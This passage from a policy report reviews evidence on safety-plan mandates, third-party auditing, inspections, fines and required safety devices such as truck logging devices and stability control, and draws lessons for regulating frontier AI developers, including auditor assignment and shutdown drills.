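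Neither draft compares laws that require plans with prescriptive rules. Bui and Kapon do offer a rough comparison. Average releases of chemicals not covered by the Clean Air Act fell by 20% between 1988 and 2003, while emissions of PM10, a heavily regulated fine dust, fell by about 34% between 1990 and 2003. These are different pollutants from different sources, so the gap is weak evidence of which type of rule works better.

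### Food plans that arrived with limits

The US government issued hazard-planning rules for seafood in 1995, for meat and poultry in 1996 and for juice in 2001. Inspectors can take their own samples of food, which helps in testing whether planning works. But the meat and poultry rule combined planning with limits on *Salmonella*, a performance-based rule, so planning might have caused all of any later fall in contamination or none of it. It is also possible that neither part would have worked alone, because plants needed the limits to take planning seriously and needed the plans to find out how to meet the limits.

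Comparing regulated plants with unregulated ones can't separate the effect of planning from that of the *Salmonella* limit, since every regulated plant was subject to both requirements. A researcher could look at plants that already met the limit before the rule. The limit required little more of them, so any improvement more likely came from planning. But those plants were probably better run than the rest, and planning may work differently in a badly run plant.

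The Department of Agriculture's review found incomplete hazard analyses at many plants, which is also reason to doubt that the plans caused most of the reduction in contamination. A plant with an incomplete analysis may still have reduced contamination by washing its equipment more often to pass the *Salmonella* test. Which rule worked matters a great deal to lawmakers who copy only the planning requirement, as California did in SB 53, though it may not matter to those who intend to use both kinds of rule.

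### Written programmes and working ones in California

The most direct evidence on paper compliance comes from workplaces in California. Since July 1991, the state has required every employer to run an Injury and Illness Prevention Program. The employer must put the programme in writing, name the people responsible for it, look for hazards and correct them, investigate injuries and train workers. *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, 2012), written for the research organisation RAND, was the first study of whether the requirement prevented injuries.

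They first compared California's rate of deaths at work with that of other states. If the rule had made workplaces much safer, California's rate should have improved relative to the others after 1991, but it did not. This suggests that any benefit was too small or too uneven to show up in a statewide figure. It does not show that the rule failed, because deaths are only a small part of the harm the rule was meant to prevent, and much else affected them.

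The researchers then studied workplaces that inspectors had visited, leaving out construction and farming because of gaps in the data. They tested whether workplaces that broke the rule had worse safety records beforehand, and whether workplaces improved after inspectors cited them and they complied. They used three sources: injury notices that employers file through their insurers, injury rates that the federal government collects mainly from workplaces with more than 40 employees, and insurance ratings based on firms' past claims.

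Inspectors found violations of the rule in about a quarter of inspections. In most cases they cited the employer only for not having a written programme, which carried a fine of $150, according to Insurance Journal (2012). In about 5% of inspections they cited a specific failing, such as not training workers or not surveying the workplace for hazards. Injuries fell by about 20% after citations for specific failings, but the researchers found no such improvement after citations for lacking a written programme.

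An employer without a written programme can comply by producing one, perhaps from a template, without changing anything else in the workplace, but an employer cited for failing to train its workers has to train them. The difference in injuries is what one would expect if the document alone does little good and the activities it describes do some good.

The inspectors' habits made this worse. The state required much more than a written programme, but officials at its safety agency told the researchers that inspectors often asked only whether the employer had one. Mendeloff thinks this is the most important reason for the rule's limited impact, and described its safety effects as "real, but not very large" in EHS Today's *Adequate Enforcement of Cal-OSHA’s I2P2 Can Reduce Injuries*.

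For a workplace with 100 employees, the 20% fall amounts to about one fewer injury a year. Preventing an injury is worth roughly $15,000 to $50,000, so this is a good return on an inspection. But the state inspects only 8,000 to 10,000 of its more than 700,000 workplaces each year, and 5% of those inspections lead to a citation for specific failings. That is 400 to 500 citations, or about one for every 1,500 workplaces. Even if every such citation prevented an injury, a researcher would be unlikely to notice the effect in statewide totals.

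The threat of inspection does not seem to have made up for these low numbers. Workplaces first inspected two decades after the rule took effect were no more likely to have a written programme than those first inspected at the start. Once inspectors had cited a workplace, they were much less likely to find another violation of the rule there. Employers apparently responded to inspections, but many did little to comply beforehand.

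The comparison between the two kinds of citation also has weaknesses. Inspectors cited missing documents mostly at very small, non-union workplaces on a first visit. They cited specific failings more often at larger workplaces and after accidents, so the different results might partly reflect the kind of workplace. Some workplaces cited after an accident may have had an unlucky year, which would exaggerate the benefit of the citation. The researchers tried to limit this problem by analysing accident investigations separately and, in the federal data, by leaving out injuries from the year of the inspection.

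A more thorough inspector is also more likely to notice poor training, and may find a broken machine guard on the same visit, so some of the fall in injuries could come from fixing the guard. Some employers without a written programme may already have been managing safety well, so a document could have added nothing. The study is better evidence for having inspectors check what employers do than for the claim that training and hazard surveys alone cut injuries by a fifth. Studies in which officials randomly choose which workplaces to inspect avoid several of these problems.

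### Careful firms choose themselves

Many firms adopt management systems without being legally required to, and these firms are often safer or cleaner than others. But the firms that volunteer may be the ones that already took safety seriously, so their better records may not justify requiring every firm to adopt such a system.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, studied American workplaces certified under OHSAS 18001, an international standard for managing health and safety, using certification records from 1995 to 2016 and federal injury data. The workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. The researchers therefore matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed. They estimate that certification cut cases of injury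 and illness by 20%.

This is encouraging, but researchers can match workplaces only on what they can observe. If a new manager who cares about safety both applies for certification and buys better equipment, the certified workplace will improve faster than its match, and the estimated effect of certification will include the manager's effect. The estimate also applies only to workplaces that wanted the system, so it doesn't show that a reluctant firm would gain as much from a legal duty.

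The 2026 study *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* found only a weak and inconsistent change in injuries among firms that merely enrolled in the programme. Firms that completed their action plans had up to 14% fewer injuries that kept workers off the job, excluding COVID-19 cases. Perhaps, much as in California, firms have to follow a plan, not just sign up, to prevent injuries. But the firms that finished may have been more committed from the start, or may have become better at handling claims, for instance by giving an injured worker lighter duties so that the injury no longer counted as lost time.

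A programme can also get credit for improvements made before it existed. In 1998, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the metal finishing industry launched a voluntary programme that measured progress from 1992. About 300 firms joined and reported cleaner operations. Jason Scott Johnston, whose work Coglianese and Nash summarise, found that many of the improvements came before the launch.

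Coglianese and Nash also describe a survey by Richard Andrews and his colleagues of 3,200 factories, some of which had adopted an environmental management system because a large customer demanded it. Managers at those factories reported more progress on energy use, recycling and spills than managers at factories without a system. The two groups' reports did not differ significantly in other areas, including compliance with environmental law. Systems that firms adopt under pressure may therefore do some good, mainly on problems that depend on good housekeeping, but the evidence is weak because the managers were judging their own factories.

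### Few companies and rare harms

These results are hard to apply to AI because the studies depend on large numbers of cases. Chemical accidents are rare at any one plant, but researchers can study many plants. At Coglianese and Nash's workshop, Paul Kleindorfer presented an analysis of nearly 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 plants. Only about a dozen AI developers have published safety policies, and the disasters at issue have to be far rarer than chemical accidents for the public to accept the technology.

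Some invented numbers show how little a count of disasters could reveal. Suppose that twelve developers each have one serious accident every ten years, or 1.2 a year between them, and that a plan requirement prevents a fifth of these. Let *N* be the number of accidents that researchers expect in some period before the law. In an equally long period after it, they expect 0.8*N*, so the difference is 0.2*N*. If accidents happen independently, chance alone makes that difference vary with a standard deviation of √(1.8*N*). For the real effect to be twice as large as the chance variation,

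0.2*N* > 2 × √(1.8*N*), so *N* > 180

At 1.2 accidents a year, it would take 150 years to record 180 accidents before the law and another 150 to record 180 after it. Thirty-six workplaces with five injuries a year each would have 180 injuries in one year. Economists could detect a 20% fall in injuries in California because injuries are common, but nobody will be able to detect a 20% fall in AI catastrophes the same way.

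The size of the effects does not apply to frontier AI developers either. Factories cut pollution partly because planning or free advice showed them cheap improvements they had missed. Frontier developers have less to learn from a state adviser. A 10% or 20% fall in pollution at thousands of small factories is also weak evidence of whether a plan would make a rich company hold back its most valuable product.

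The findings on how firms respond to being checked apply better to AI. California workplaces improved when inspectors cited employers for what they had failed to do. SB 53 provides for no inspectors, so enforcement may concentrate on missing or incomplete documents, much like the $150 citations but with larger fines. A law could instead let officials ask for the latest results of a safety test that a developer promised in its framework. Illinois's annual audits come closer to this.

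The response to reporting penalties suggests that AI companies may put more effort into commitments that outsiders can check. Anyone with access to a model can test whether it refuses to help with a weapon, but few people outside the company can tell how well the company monitors the models its own engineers use. A plan requirement could therefore improve refusals without much improving internal monitoring.

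Selection will also distort comparisons between AI companies. The leading developers first wrote their frameworks voluntarily, so a company with a framework may be safer because it is more cautious, or may just be larger and more exposed to criticism. Comparing it with a company that has none would not show the framework's effect. Companies can also read one another's frameworks, so a good idea written to satisfy one state's law may spread to developers that the law does not cover, as ideas spread between factories in the same industry.

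Disasters are too rare to count, so researchers will probably count incidents and near misses, and most of those figures will come from the companies. As with the filing fees, the figures may rise only because companies report more fully, or fall because they have learned to classify incidents differently. An auditor would provide much better evidence by counting incidents directly from a sample of the companies' system logs, using the same definition before and after the law.

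## Field studies of inspection, auditing and fines

Plan requirements and shutdown requirements both depend on somebody checking the firm, and on the firm losing something if it fails the check. An outside auditor helps only if they have a reason to report honestly. Economists tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment that chose by lottery which plants got a new kind of audit. Because the assignment was random, the result does not depend on assuming that the two groups of plants would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

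### Auditors chosen by the plants they check

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat went to court over factory waste in an irrigation canal. The state's High Court then required heavily polluting plants to be audited every year. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, the written rules said that audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, that no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and that anyone who filed inaccurate reports could lose the right to work as an auditor.

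*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards had failed. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800 at the time), but plants reported paying about 24,000 on average. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

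The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For the audits of 2009 and 2010, 240 plants kept the old system and 233 got a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
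- Staff from engineering colleges made surprise visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also sent the colleges to some plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors. At these plants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For airborne particles, the auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the colleges found 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to comply but not low enough to raise suspicion.

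The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so better auditors do not explain the change.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Weaker evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus had an effect, since reported pollution at plants under the new system fell through the first year and then jumped just when the bonus began. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. With higher pay but no rechecks, for instance, an auditor could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings.

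### Which plants became cleaner

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a difference of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water was not treated further elsewhere. Those plants averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30.

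Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and it was clear only for water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also make the estimated fall in pollution larger, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The dirtiest plants probably responded most because the board mostly kept its severe penalties for them. When it found a plant slightly over the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. Honest audits made little difference to a plant that was slightly over, since the board was unlikely to punish it severely even when it knew about the violation.

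Under an AI law that pays for auditors but leaves officials with weak powers, an accurate report that a developer has broken its framework may change little if the worst penalty is a fine the company can easily afford.

### How much of the reform lasted

The board approved the reforms in 2012 and began using random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015, after the court agreed. By 2019 it had still not introduced independent on-site rechecks, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, which had helped to fund the experiment. Board officials instead reviewed the auditors' reports at their desks. A former official said the board had adopted only the practicable suggestions.

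India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later examined 26 of the audit reports from 2017 to 2019. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, records that some readings in the audit reports did not match those from the board's own inspections or from monitors installed at the plants. Only six reports gave the total amount of air pollution a plant emitted, and five of those totals were wrong. The state government replied that its limits apply to concentrations, not totals. Twenty-six reports are too few to show how honest auditors were in general. The mismatches could also reflect day-to-day changes in pollution, and a second measurement on site would have helped to explain them.

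India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national Environment Audit Rules in August 2025 that also adopt only part of the package. The rules call for random assignment but list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's tasks and leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not address the conflict of interest when a company pays its auditor. It also reports that nearly half of the posts at the state pollution boards are vacant, so the boards may struggle to act on what auditors tell them.

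### Random inspections of workplaces

Government inspectors aren't paid by the firms they inspect, but the effect of their inspections is hard to measure because they often visit just after an accident, when injuries would probably fall anyway. California's safety agency avoided this problem between 1996 and 2006 by randomly choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect.

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not picked. They matched each inspected workplace with one in the same industry and region, taking the closest in number of employees when there were several. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injury claims by 26% more. In testimony to Congress under the same title,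 Levine (2012) said there was evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years.

The researchers took their figures from insurance claims because inspections can distort a firm's own injury log. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after the federal safety agency fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping.

The study found no sign that inspections reduced employment. Its best estimate was that employment rose by 2.7%, with a plausible range from a 0.5% fall to a 5.8% rise. Inspected firms were also about as likely to survive as uninspected firms. The estimate for sales is much less precise, ranging from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise, so the study could have missed a moderate loss of sales.

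A much larger study by the same researchers, based on a federal inspection lottery covering 13,251 of the country's most hazardous workplaces between 2001 and 2010, found a smaller benefit. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the foundation that funded the work, reports that inspection led to about 4% fewer injuries serious enough to keep people off work, or 0.8 fewer per inspection over four years. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because inspectors also visited about a quarter of the workplaces not selected by the lottery.

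The two results are not directly comparable, since the California study counted all injury claims and included only single-site firms. Still, 9.4% looks optimistic for other places. Even the smaller effect may justify the expense of an inspection, which cost the agency about $3,400. The RAND study of California's safety programmes valued each injury at $15,000 to $50,000. At those values, preventing 0.8 injuries is worth $12,000 to $40,000. This comparison leaves out what employers spent on fixing hazards.

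Neither study shows whether plans or prescriptive rules work better, because inspectors enforce both on the same visit. The studies suggest that occasional inspections can change how a firm behaves without obviously hurting its finances.

### One mill's fine and its neighbours

Fines can also influence firms that no inspector has visited. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills, which had to report their water pollution every month. Between 1988 and 1996, the mills committed 423 violations and received only 24 fines, averaging $48,000.

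In the year after a mill was fined, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds. Other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill. Shimshack and Ward think managers took the fine as a sign that the regulator was willing to punish, and raised their estimates of the risk of being fined. In the second year, the fine reduced violations at other mills by only about 27%, perhaps because managers pay more attention to recent events.

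Violations were already uncommon, at just over 2% of mills in an average month. A state with ten mills would average about 2.4 violations a year, and a fine would bring that down to 0.8. Raising the size of the fine by 1% cut the chance of a violation by about 0.11%, so doubling it would cut the chance by only about 7% if the same relationship held.

An extra inspection had a much smaller effect than an extra fine, and formal notices without a fine had no detectable effect. Inspections may still be needed, because every mill in the study already had about one a year, and without them the mills might have reported their pollution less honestly.

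This is weaker evidence than the experiments because regulators decided when to impose fines. A state may fine a mill after a run of violations that was about to end anyway, or at the same time as it appoints stricter officials and tightens its permits. Shimshack and Ward adjusted for lasting differences between mills and for national trends, but they could not rule out every such local change. Their estimate also depends on only 24 fines, imposed by eight of the 23 authorities in the study.

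The mills also supplied the pollution figures, which would look the same whether a fine frightened managers into preventing violations or into hiding them. Shimshack and Ward found that mills reported similar results whether or not an inspector was present, and they note that managers could go to prison for lying. But inspectors discussed each visit with the mill beforehand, so a mill could have run more cleanly during the visit.

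Firms obey rules for reasons besides fear of punishment. Stafford (2011), in *Do 'Carrots' Work?*, found that federal advice improved compliance with hazardous waste rules, and she describes firms that broke the rules through ignorance. In New Hampshire, fewer than half of hazardous waste producers met the training requirements, and many wrongly believed their ordinary safety training was enough. Such advice would probably help a small company that builds products on someone else's model more than it would help a frontier developer with its own lawyers.

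### Assigning and paying AI auditors

The Gujarat experiment is a good argument against letting AI developers pick their auditors. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the result, but the developer still hires the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. Developers that use California's voluntary scheme under SB 813 will also choose their own verifiers. California's advisory panel raised the idea of having the state assign auditors to companies. This would remove the developer's choice, but the state would also have to control the fee.

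AI differs from Gujarat's textile industry in ways that affect how audits should be arranged. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn how a client works. Longer assignments would suit AI developers, whose testing systems and security take time to understand. Duflo and colleagues also note that auditors have more reason to protect their reputations in a market with only a few firms, but that recent American experience suggests concern for reputation isn't enough without official oversight.

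A lottery also needs several qualified candidates. If only three organisations can test a frontier model properly, and two of them have worked for the developer, only one candidate remains. Paying auditors from a common fund would still help, because an auditor could then criticise a developer without losing income.

Rechecking is the hardest part of the reform to copy in AI auditing. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment. A second AI auditor could rerun a test for dangerous abilities on a saved copy of the same model, and the two scores should be close. But two honest experts may disagree about whether a risk plan is adequate, so their disagreement would not show that either was lenient or careless. Officials would also have no obvious standard for awarding an accuracy bonus.

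Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose an auditor has judged ten plans and officials have two of them judged again. Honest experts disagree about a plan 30% of the time, and a lenient auditor's verdicts differ from an honest expert's 50% of the time. The chance of at least one disagreement is

honest auditor: 1 − 0.7² = 51%

lenient auditor: 1 − 0.5² = 75%

A disagreement is therefore poor evidence of leniency. Suppose instead that the auditor times shutdown drills, where honest observers disagree about a pass only 2% of the time. An honest auditor then has a 4% chance of at least one disagreement in two checks (1 − 0.98²), while a lenient one who is wrong half the time still has a 75% chance. Officials could reasonably investigate after a single disagreement.

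### Timing a drill and judging a plan

A shutdown requirement is easier to check because an inspector can order a stop and time it. Officials could do part of the check without trusting the company. They could send requests to the model from test accounts on every service that offers it, much as Simon Willison's script did in June 2026, and record when the last answer arrives. But they would need access to the company's systems to see whether tasks that AI agents had already started also stopped.

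| Question | Shutdown requirement | Plan requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Does the firm have what the law demands? | Order a stop and time it | Read the document |
| Is it good enough? | Compare the time with a legal limit | Ask experts, who may disagree |
| Does it work in practice? | Hold the drill on live systems | Check records, rerun tests and interview staff |
| Can another team repeat the check? | Yes | For test results, but much less so for judgements |
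| How could the firm mislead the checker? | Prepare specially for an announced drill | Write the plan for the auditor instead of the engineers |

Surprise matters because firms can prepare for a drill they expect. Gujarat's plants knew when their auditors were coming and could run their cleaning equipment that day, but they did not know when the colleges would visit. A developer that knows when a drill is coming can have its best engineers waiting, while a surprise drill at night would test whoever is on duty.

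Some parts of a plan are almost as easy to check. If a company promises in its framework to test for biological risk before every release, an auditor can find out whether it ran the test, on which version of the model and when. The auditor can also repeat the test. Lawmakers could make plan requirements easier to enforce by requiring companies to state their main commitments in a form that can be checked like this, though companies might then promise less.

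A requirement can be easy to check without being valuable. Gujarat's auditors measured pollution, the harm the court wanted to reduce. A shutdown drill measures how quickly a system can be shut down, but a fast shutdown prevents harm only if somebody notices the problem in time. The hazards that a good plan would uncover may matter more than shutdown speed, even though inspectors cannot measure them in the same way.

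Fines are also likely to work better where a breach is easy to identify. There are so few frontier developers that all of them would hear about the first fine within hours, and if they responded as the paper mills did, a modest penalty could influence companies that had not paid it. But a mill's managers knew what counted as a violation, because the permit set a numerical limit and the mill reported its pollution every month. If a developer were fined for taking three hours to stop a model when the limit was one, its rivals would understand the violation just as clearly. They would learn much less about what to change from a fine for an inadequate risk assessment.

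## Statistical studies of rules that require a safety device

Researchers have studied whether requiring a safety device makes people safer by comparing accidents with and without such devices in industries other than AI. The results differ widely for three devices required in the United States. Electronic logs made truck drivers obey the limits on their hours, but crashes did not visibly fall. Stability control in cars has saved thousands of lives. Economists disagree about whether child-resistant medicine bottles make children safer.

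### Electronic logs in trucks

US rules limit truck drivers to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour working window, because tired drivers are more likely to crash. Drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which they could easily falsify. Since 18 December 2017, nearly all have had to use an electronic logging device, which records when the truck is moving. The Department of Transportation had forecast that this requirement would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year, according to a University of Arkansas research summary.

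Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, tested this with a difference-in-differences comparison. The control group was eight large trucking companies that had installed the devices years earlier, so the rule changed little for them. The comparison group was small companies, most of which waited until the law required them to install the devices. The data covered four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018.

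Compliance with the hours rules improved after the ELD mandate. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, in MHL News, reports that before the mandate, inspectors found a deliberate violation, such as a false log, in 10.6% of inspections of independent owner-operators. The figure dropped to 8.0% when the mandate took effect and to 6.0% when strict enforcement began in April 2018. The largest companies had little room to improve, since their rate was only 1–2% before the mandate, according to the National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024).

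There was no clear fall in crashes. Owner-operators had 11.6% more crashes a week in 2018 than in the same months of 2017, and companies with two to six trucks had a similar increase. Large companies had a slight fall that could easily be chance. Growth in freight could explain the increases, because more trucks on the road would mean more crashes. But when the researchers adjusted for freight volumes and the number of registered companies, small companies still showed no improvement relative to large ones, and may have become worse.

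The study is better evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. The government's forecast reduction of 1,844 crashes is about 3.5% of the 52,000 injury crashes that tractor-trailers and similar trucks have in a typical year. A study with less than nine months of data after the rule could miss a reduction that small.

### Why safer hours may not have made safer roads

The researchers think drivers sped up. Trucking companies pay most long-distance drivers by the mile or by the load, so a driver who has to stop on time loses money and can make up some of the loss by driving faster. Violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely, rose about 43% among owner-operators, from 248 to 356 a week. They rose 18.6% at companies with two to six trucks and 6.5% at large ones. The University of Arkansas summary gives a lower estimate of 26% for single-truck companies.

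Economists call this offsetting behaviour, meaning that people respond to a safety measure by taking more risk in some other way. It does not take much of it to cancel a benefit. In a federal study of truck crashes that the National Academies cite, investigators judged that fatigue was a factor in 13% of them and driving too fast in 22.9%. Suppose that logging devices prevented a fifth of the crashes involving fatigue (an invented figure). Total crashes would fall by

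0.13 × 0.20 = 2.6%

and a rise of about 11% in crashes involving excessive speed would cancel this, because 0.229 × 0.11 is about 2.5%. This is a rough guide, since many crashes have several causes and the investigators relied on judgement.

An analyst quoted by the trade magazine CCJ disputes that drivers sped up. He compared the eight months before strict enforcement with the eight months after and found a dramatic fall in speeding violations across the industry. He credited the tracking systems that companies often buy along with the logging device, because these systems let managers see how fast a truck is going. However, his "before" period includes more than three months when the rule already applied, and the industry total can fall while violations rise at small companies. Both findings could be right, because an owner-operator has no manager watching the speed data.

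The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking, reported that the share of inspections that found a breach of the main hours limits fell from 1.19% in December 2017 to 0.77% in December 2021. But *The Electronic Logging Devices Oversight Report to Congress* (2023) also explains that the agency could not easily isolate the devices' effect on safety, because it had changed the hours rules in 2020 and suspended them for some loads during the pandemic.

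Some devices also failed to do what the law required. Manufacturers certify their own products. In November 2026 the agency took 133 devices off its register, the most it had ever removed at once. Lockridge (2026), in *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*, reports that some suppliers allegedly let trucking companies phone a support line to erase driving time while the truck was on the road. Others uploaded false logs during inspections. Some logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 miles per hour, which made driving time look shorter.

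Under a device requirement, this is the equivalent of paper compliance, because the truck has an approved device but the driver works the same hours as before. According to Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process*, the agency blamed self-certification for letting suppliers re-register revoked devices. An AI developer that certified its own shutdown mechanism could similarly exaggerate how well it works, although there are so few developers that officials could test every mechanism themselves.

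### Stability control in cars

Electronic stability control monitors a car's motion and automatically applies the brakes when the car begins to slide, to help the driver regain control. All new cars and light trucks sold in the United States have had to include it since 1 September 2011, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Estimating lives saved by Electronic Stability Control nationwide* (2014).

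The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has used crash records to estimate the effect of electronic stability control several times. Its 2011 analysis found 23% fewer fatal crashes for cars with the system and 20% fewer for light trucks and vans. An earlier analysis found reductions of 14% for cars and 28% for light trucks and vans, but the 14% could have been due to chance. The exact size of the benefit is therefore uncertain.

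Fatal crashes that began with a rollover fell by 56% for cars, while police-reported crashes of all kinds fell by only about 5%. This difference is good evidence that stability control was responsible, because a device that prevents skidding should mainly reduce skids and rollovers. Careful drivers may have been more likely to buy cars with stability control, but they should have fewer crashes of every kind.

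NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011-2015* puts the number of lives saved at 896 in 2011, rising to 1,949 in 2015, and at more than 7,000 over the five years. Nobody can count people who did not die, so these numbers are calculations based on the estimated effect. Suppose that 770 people die in equipped cars in a year and that the system cuts deaths by 23%. Without it, the number of deaths would have been

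770 ÷ (1 − 0.23) = 1,000

so the system saved 230 people. The annual total grows as new cars replace old ones, even if the system in each car works no better than before.

These figures measure the effect of the device, not the effect of the law. Ford had already promised to make stability control standard by 2009, and Hyundai had made it standard on one of its main models in 2006, so some of the 7,000 people would have survived without the law. The law mattered most for cars whose makers would otherwise have waited to add stability control or charged extra for it. The trucking study estimated the effect of the rule itself, so its result is not directly comparable.

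Still, there are good reasons for an automatic device to do better than a logbook. The driver does not have to notice the skid, remember the device or decide to use it, and the computer responds while there is still time to recover. Drivers also gain nothing by defeating it. Some may take corners faster because they trust it, but the regulator's figures already include any resulting crashes and still show a large benefit.

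### Child-resistant medicine bottles

In 1972 the US government began requiring aspirin and some other medicines to have caps that young children would struggle to open. Viscusi (1984), in *The Lulling Effect*, found that the rule had no significant effect on aspirin poisonings, and that children's ingestion of painkillers in general had risen alarmingly after 1972. He suggested that parents had become less careful, perhaps leaving a bottle open because the cap was a nuisance, or within reach because they believed it was "child proof".

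Viscusi (1985), in *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, examined the whole programme of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the agency that took over such rules. He found no clear benefit in national accident figures or the agency's injury data, and concluded that any effect was too small to estimate reliably.

Rodgers (1996), in *The safety effects of child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs*, reached a much more favourable result. He calculated how many children under five died from swallowing prescription medicines each year from 1964 to 1992, and used a statistical model to estimate how many would have died after 1974 without the caps. According to Packaging World's *CR packaging matters*, the caps prevented about 460 deaths, or 45% of those the model projected, which is about 24 a year. Including aspirin raises the estimate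 to about 700, according to CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives*.

The two economists measured different things:

| | Viscusi (1984) | Rodgers (1996) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Poisonings and ingestions | Deaths |
| Medicines | Aspirin and other painkillers | Prescription medicines taken by mouth |
| Years after the rule | About a decade at most | Nearly two decades |
| Counts harm from other medicines? | Yes, for painkillers | No |

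A cap could reduce deaths without reducing ingestions much, for instance if opening the bottle leaves a child less time to swallow a dangerous number of pills. The caps may also have worked better once families had replaced their old bottles. If parents who trusted the caps became careless with medicines that didn't have them, the resulting poisonings would appear in Viscusi's figures for painkillers but not in Rodgers's count of deaths from prescription drugs.

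Each method has a weakness. The rise in painkiller ingestions that Viscusi found may not show that parents were careless, because families may have bought more non-aspirin painkillers. Rodgers had to project what would have happened over nearly twenty years without the rule. Child deaths from accidents were falling anyway, and better medical care could have saved some of the children he counts as saved by the caps. The CPSC says its analysis accounted for the general decline and for changes in how much medicine people used, which addresses part of this problem. Rodgers also worked for the CPSC, which had an interest in showing that its rule worked.

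On balance, the caps probably saved lives, because deaths are the more important outcome and the estimated fall in deaths is large. Viscusi was probably right about some parents, though. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, adults had not closed the cap properly in 18% of cases where children swallowed medicine and had moved the medicine to another container in 25%, and a child-resistant cap gives no protection in either situation.

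### Where a shutdown function fits

The results depend on whether the device acts on the cause of the harm, whether people can offset it, and whether it works unattended.

| Device | Acts on the cause of harm? | Can people offset it? | Works unattended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic log | Partly; it discourages long hours, one of many causes of crashes | Yes, by driving faster | It records by itself, but somebody has to check the log |
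| Stability control | Yes, it counters the skid | A little, by cornering faster | Yes |
| Child-resistant cap | Yes, it keeps the child from the medicine | Yes, by leaving the bottle open or within reach | Only after an adult closes it |
| Model shutdown function | Yes, while the model is doing the damage on machines the developer controls | Yes, by testing less or releasing sooner | No, unless the developer automates it |

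Three devices are too few to prove that these features explain the results, and the studies vary in quality, but the pattern is plausible. A shutdown function resembles stability control only in the first column. Halting inference stops whatever the model is doing, much as braking counters a skid, but it doesn't undo damage or correct the fault that made the model dangerous.

Offsetting would take a different form in AI. A truck driver speeds because the logging rule leaves the pay system unchanged, and a shutdown requirement likewise leaves a developer's reasons to release quickly unchanged. Managers might approve a doubtful model because they can always withdraw it. If the shutdown function prevents 20% of the harm from released models, a 25% increase in the harm those models would otherwise cause is enough to cancel the benefit:

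1.25 × 0.80 = 1

Nobody has measured whether AI companies behave this way. The requirement might also have little effect either way, because developers that can already stop their models are like the large trucking companies that had logging devices before the law required them.

The greatest difference from stability control is that somebody has to trigger the shutdown, as with every action listed in the AI Kill Switch Act. Suppose that staff have a 60% chance of noticing a dangerous incident in time, a 70% chance of then deciding to stop the model soon enough, and a 90% chance that the mechanism works. The chance of preventing the harm is

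0.60 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 38%

A perfect mechanism would raise this only to 42%, while improving the chance of noticing from 60% to 80% would raise it to 50%. These invented percentages illustrate why a law that regulates only the mechanism may leave most of the risk in place.

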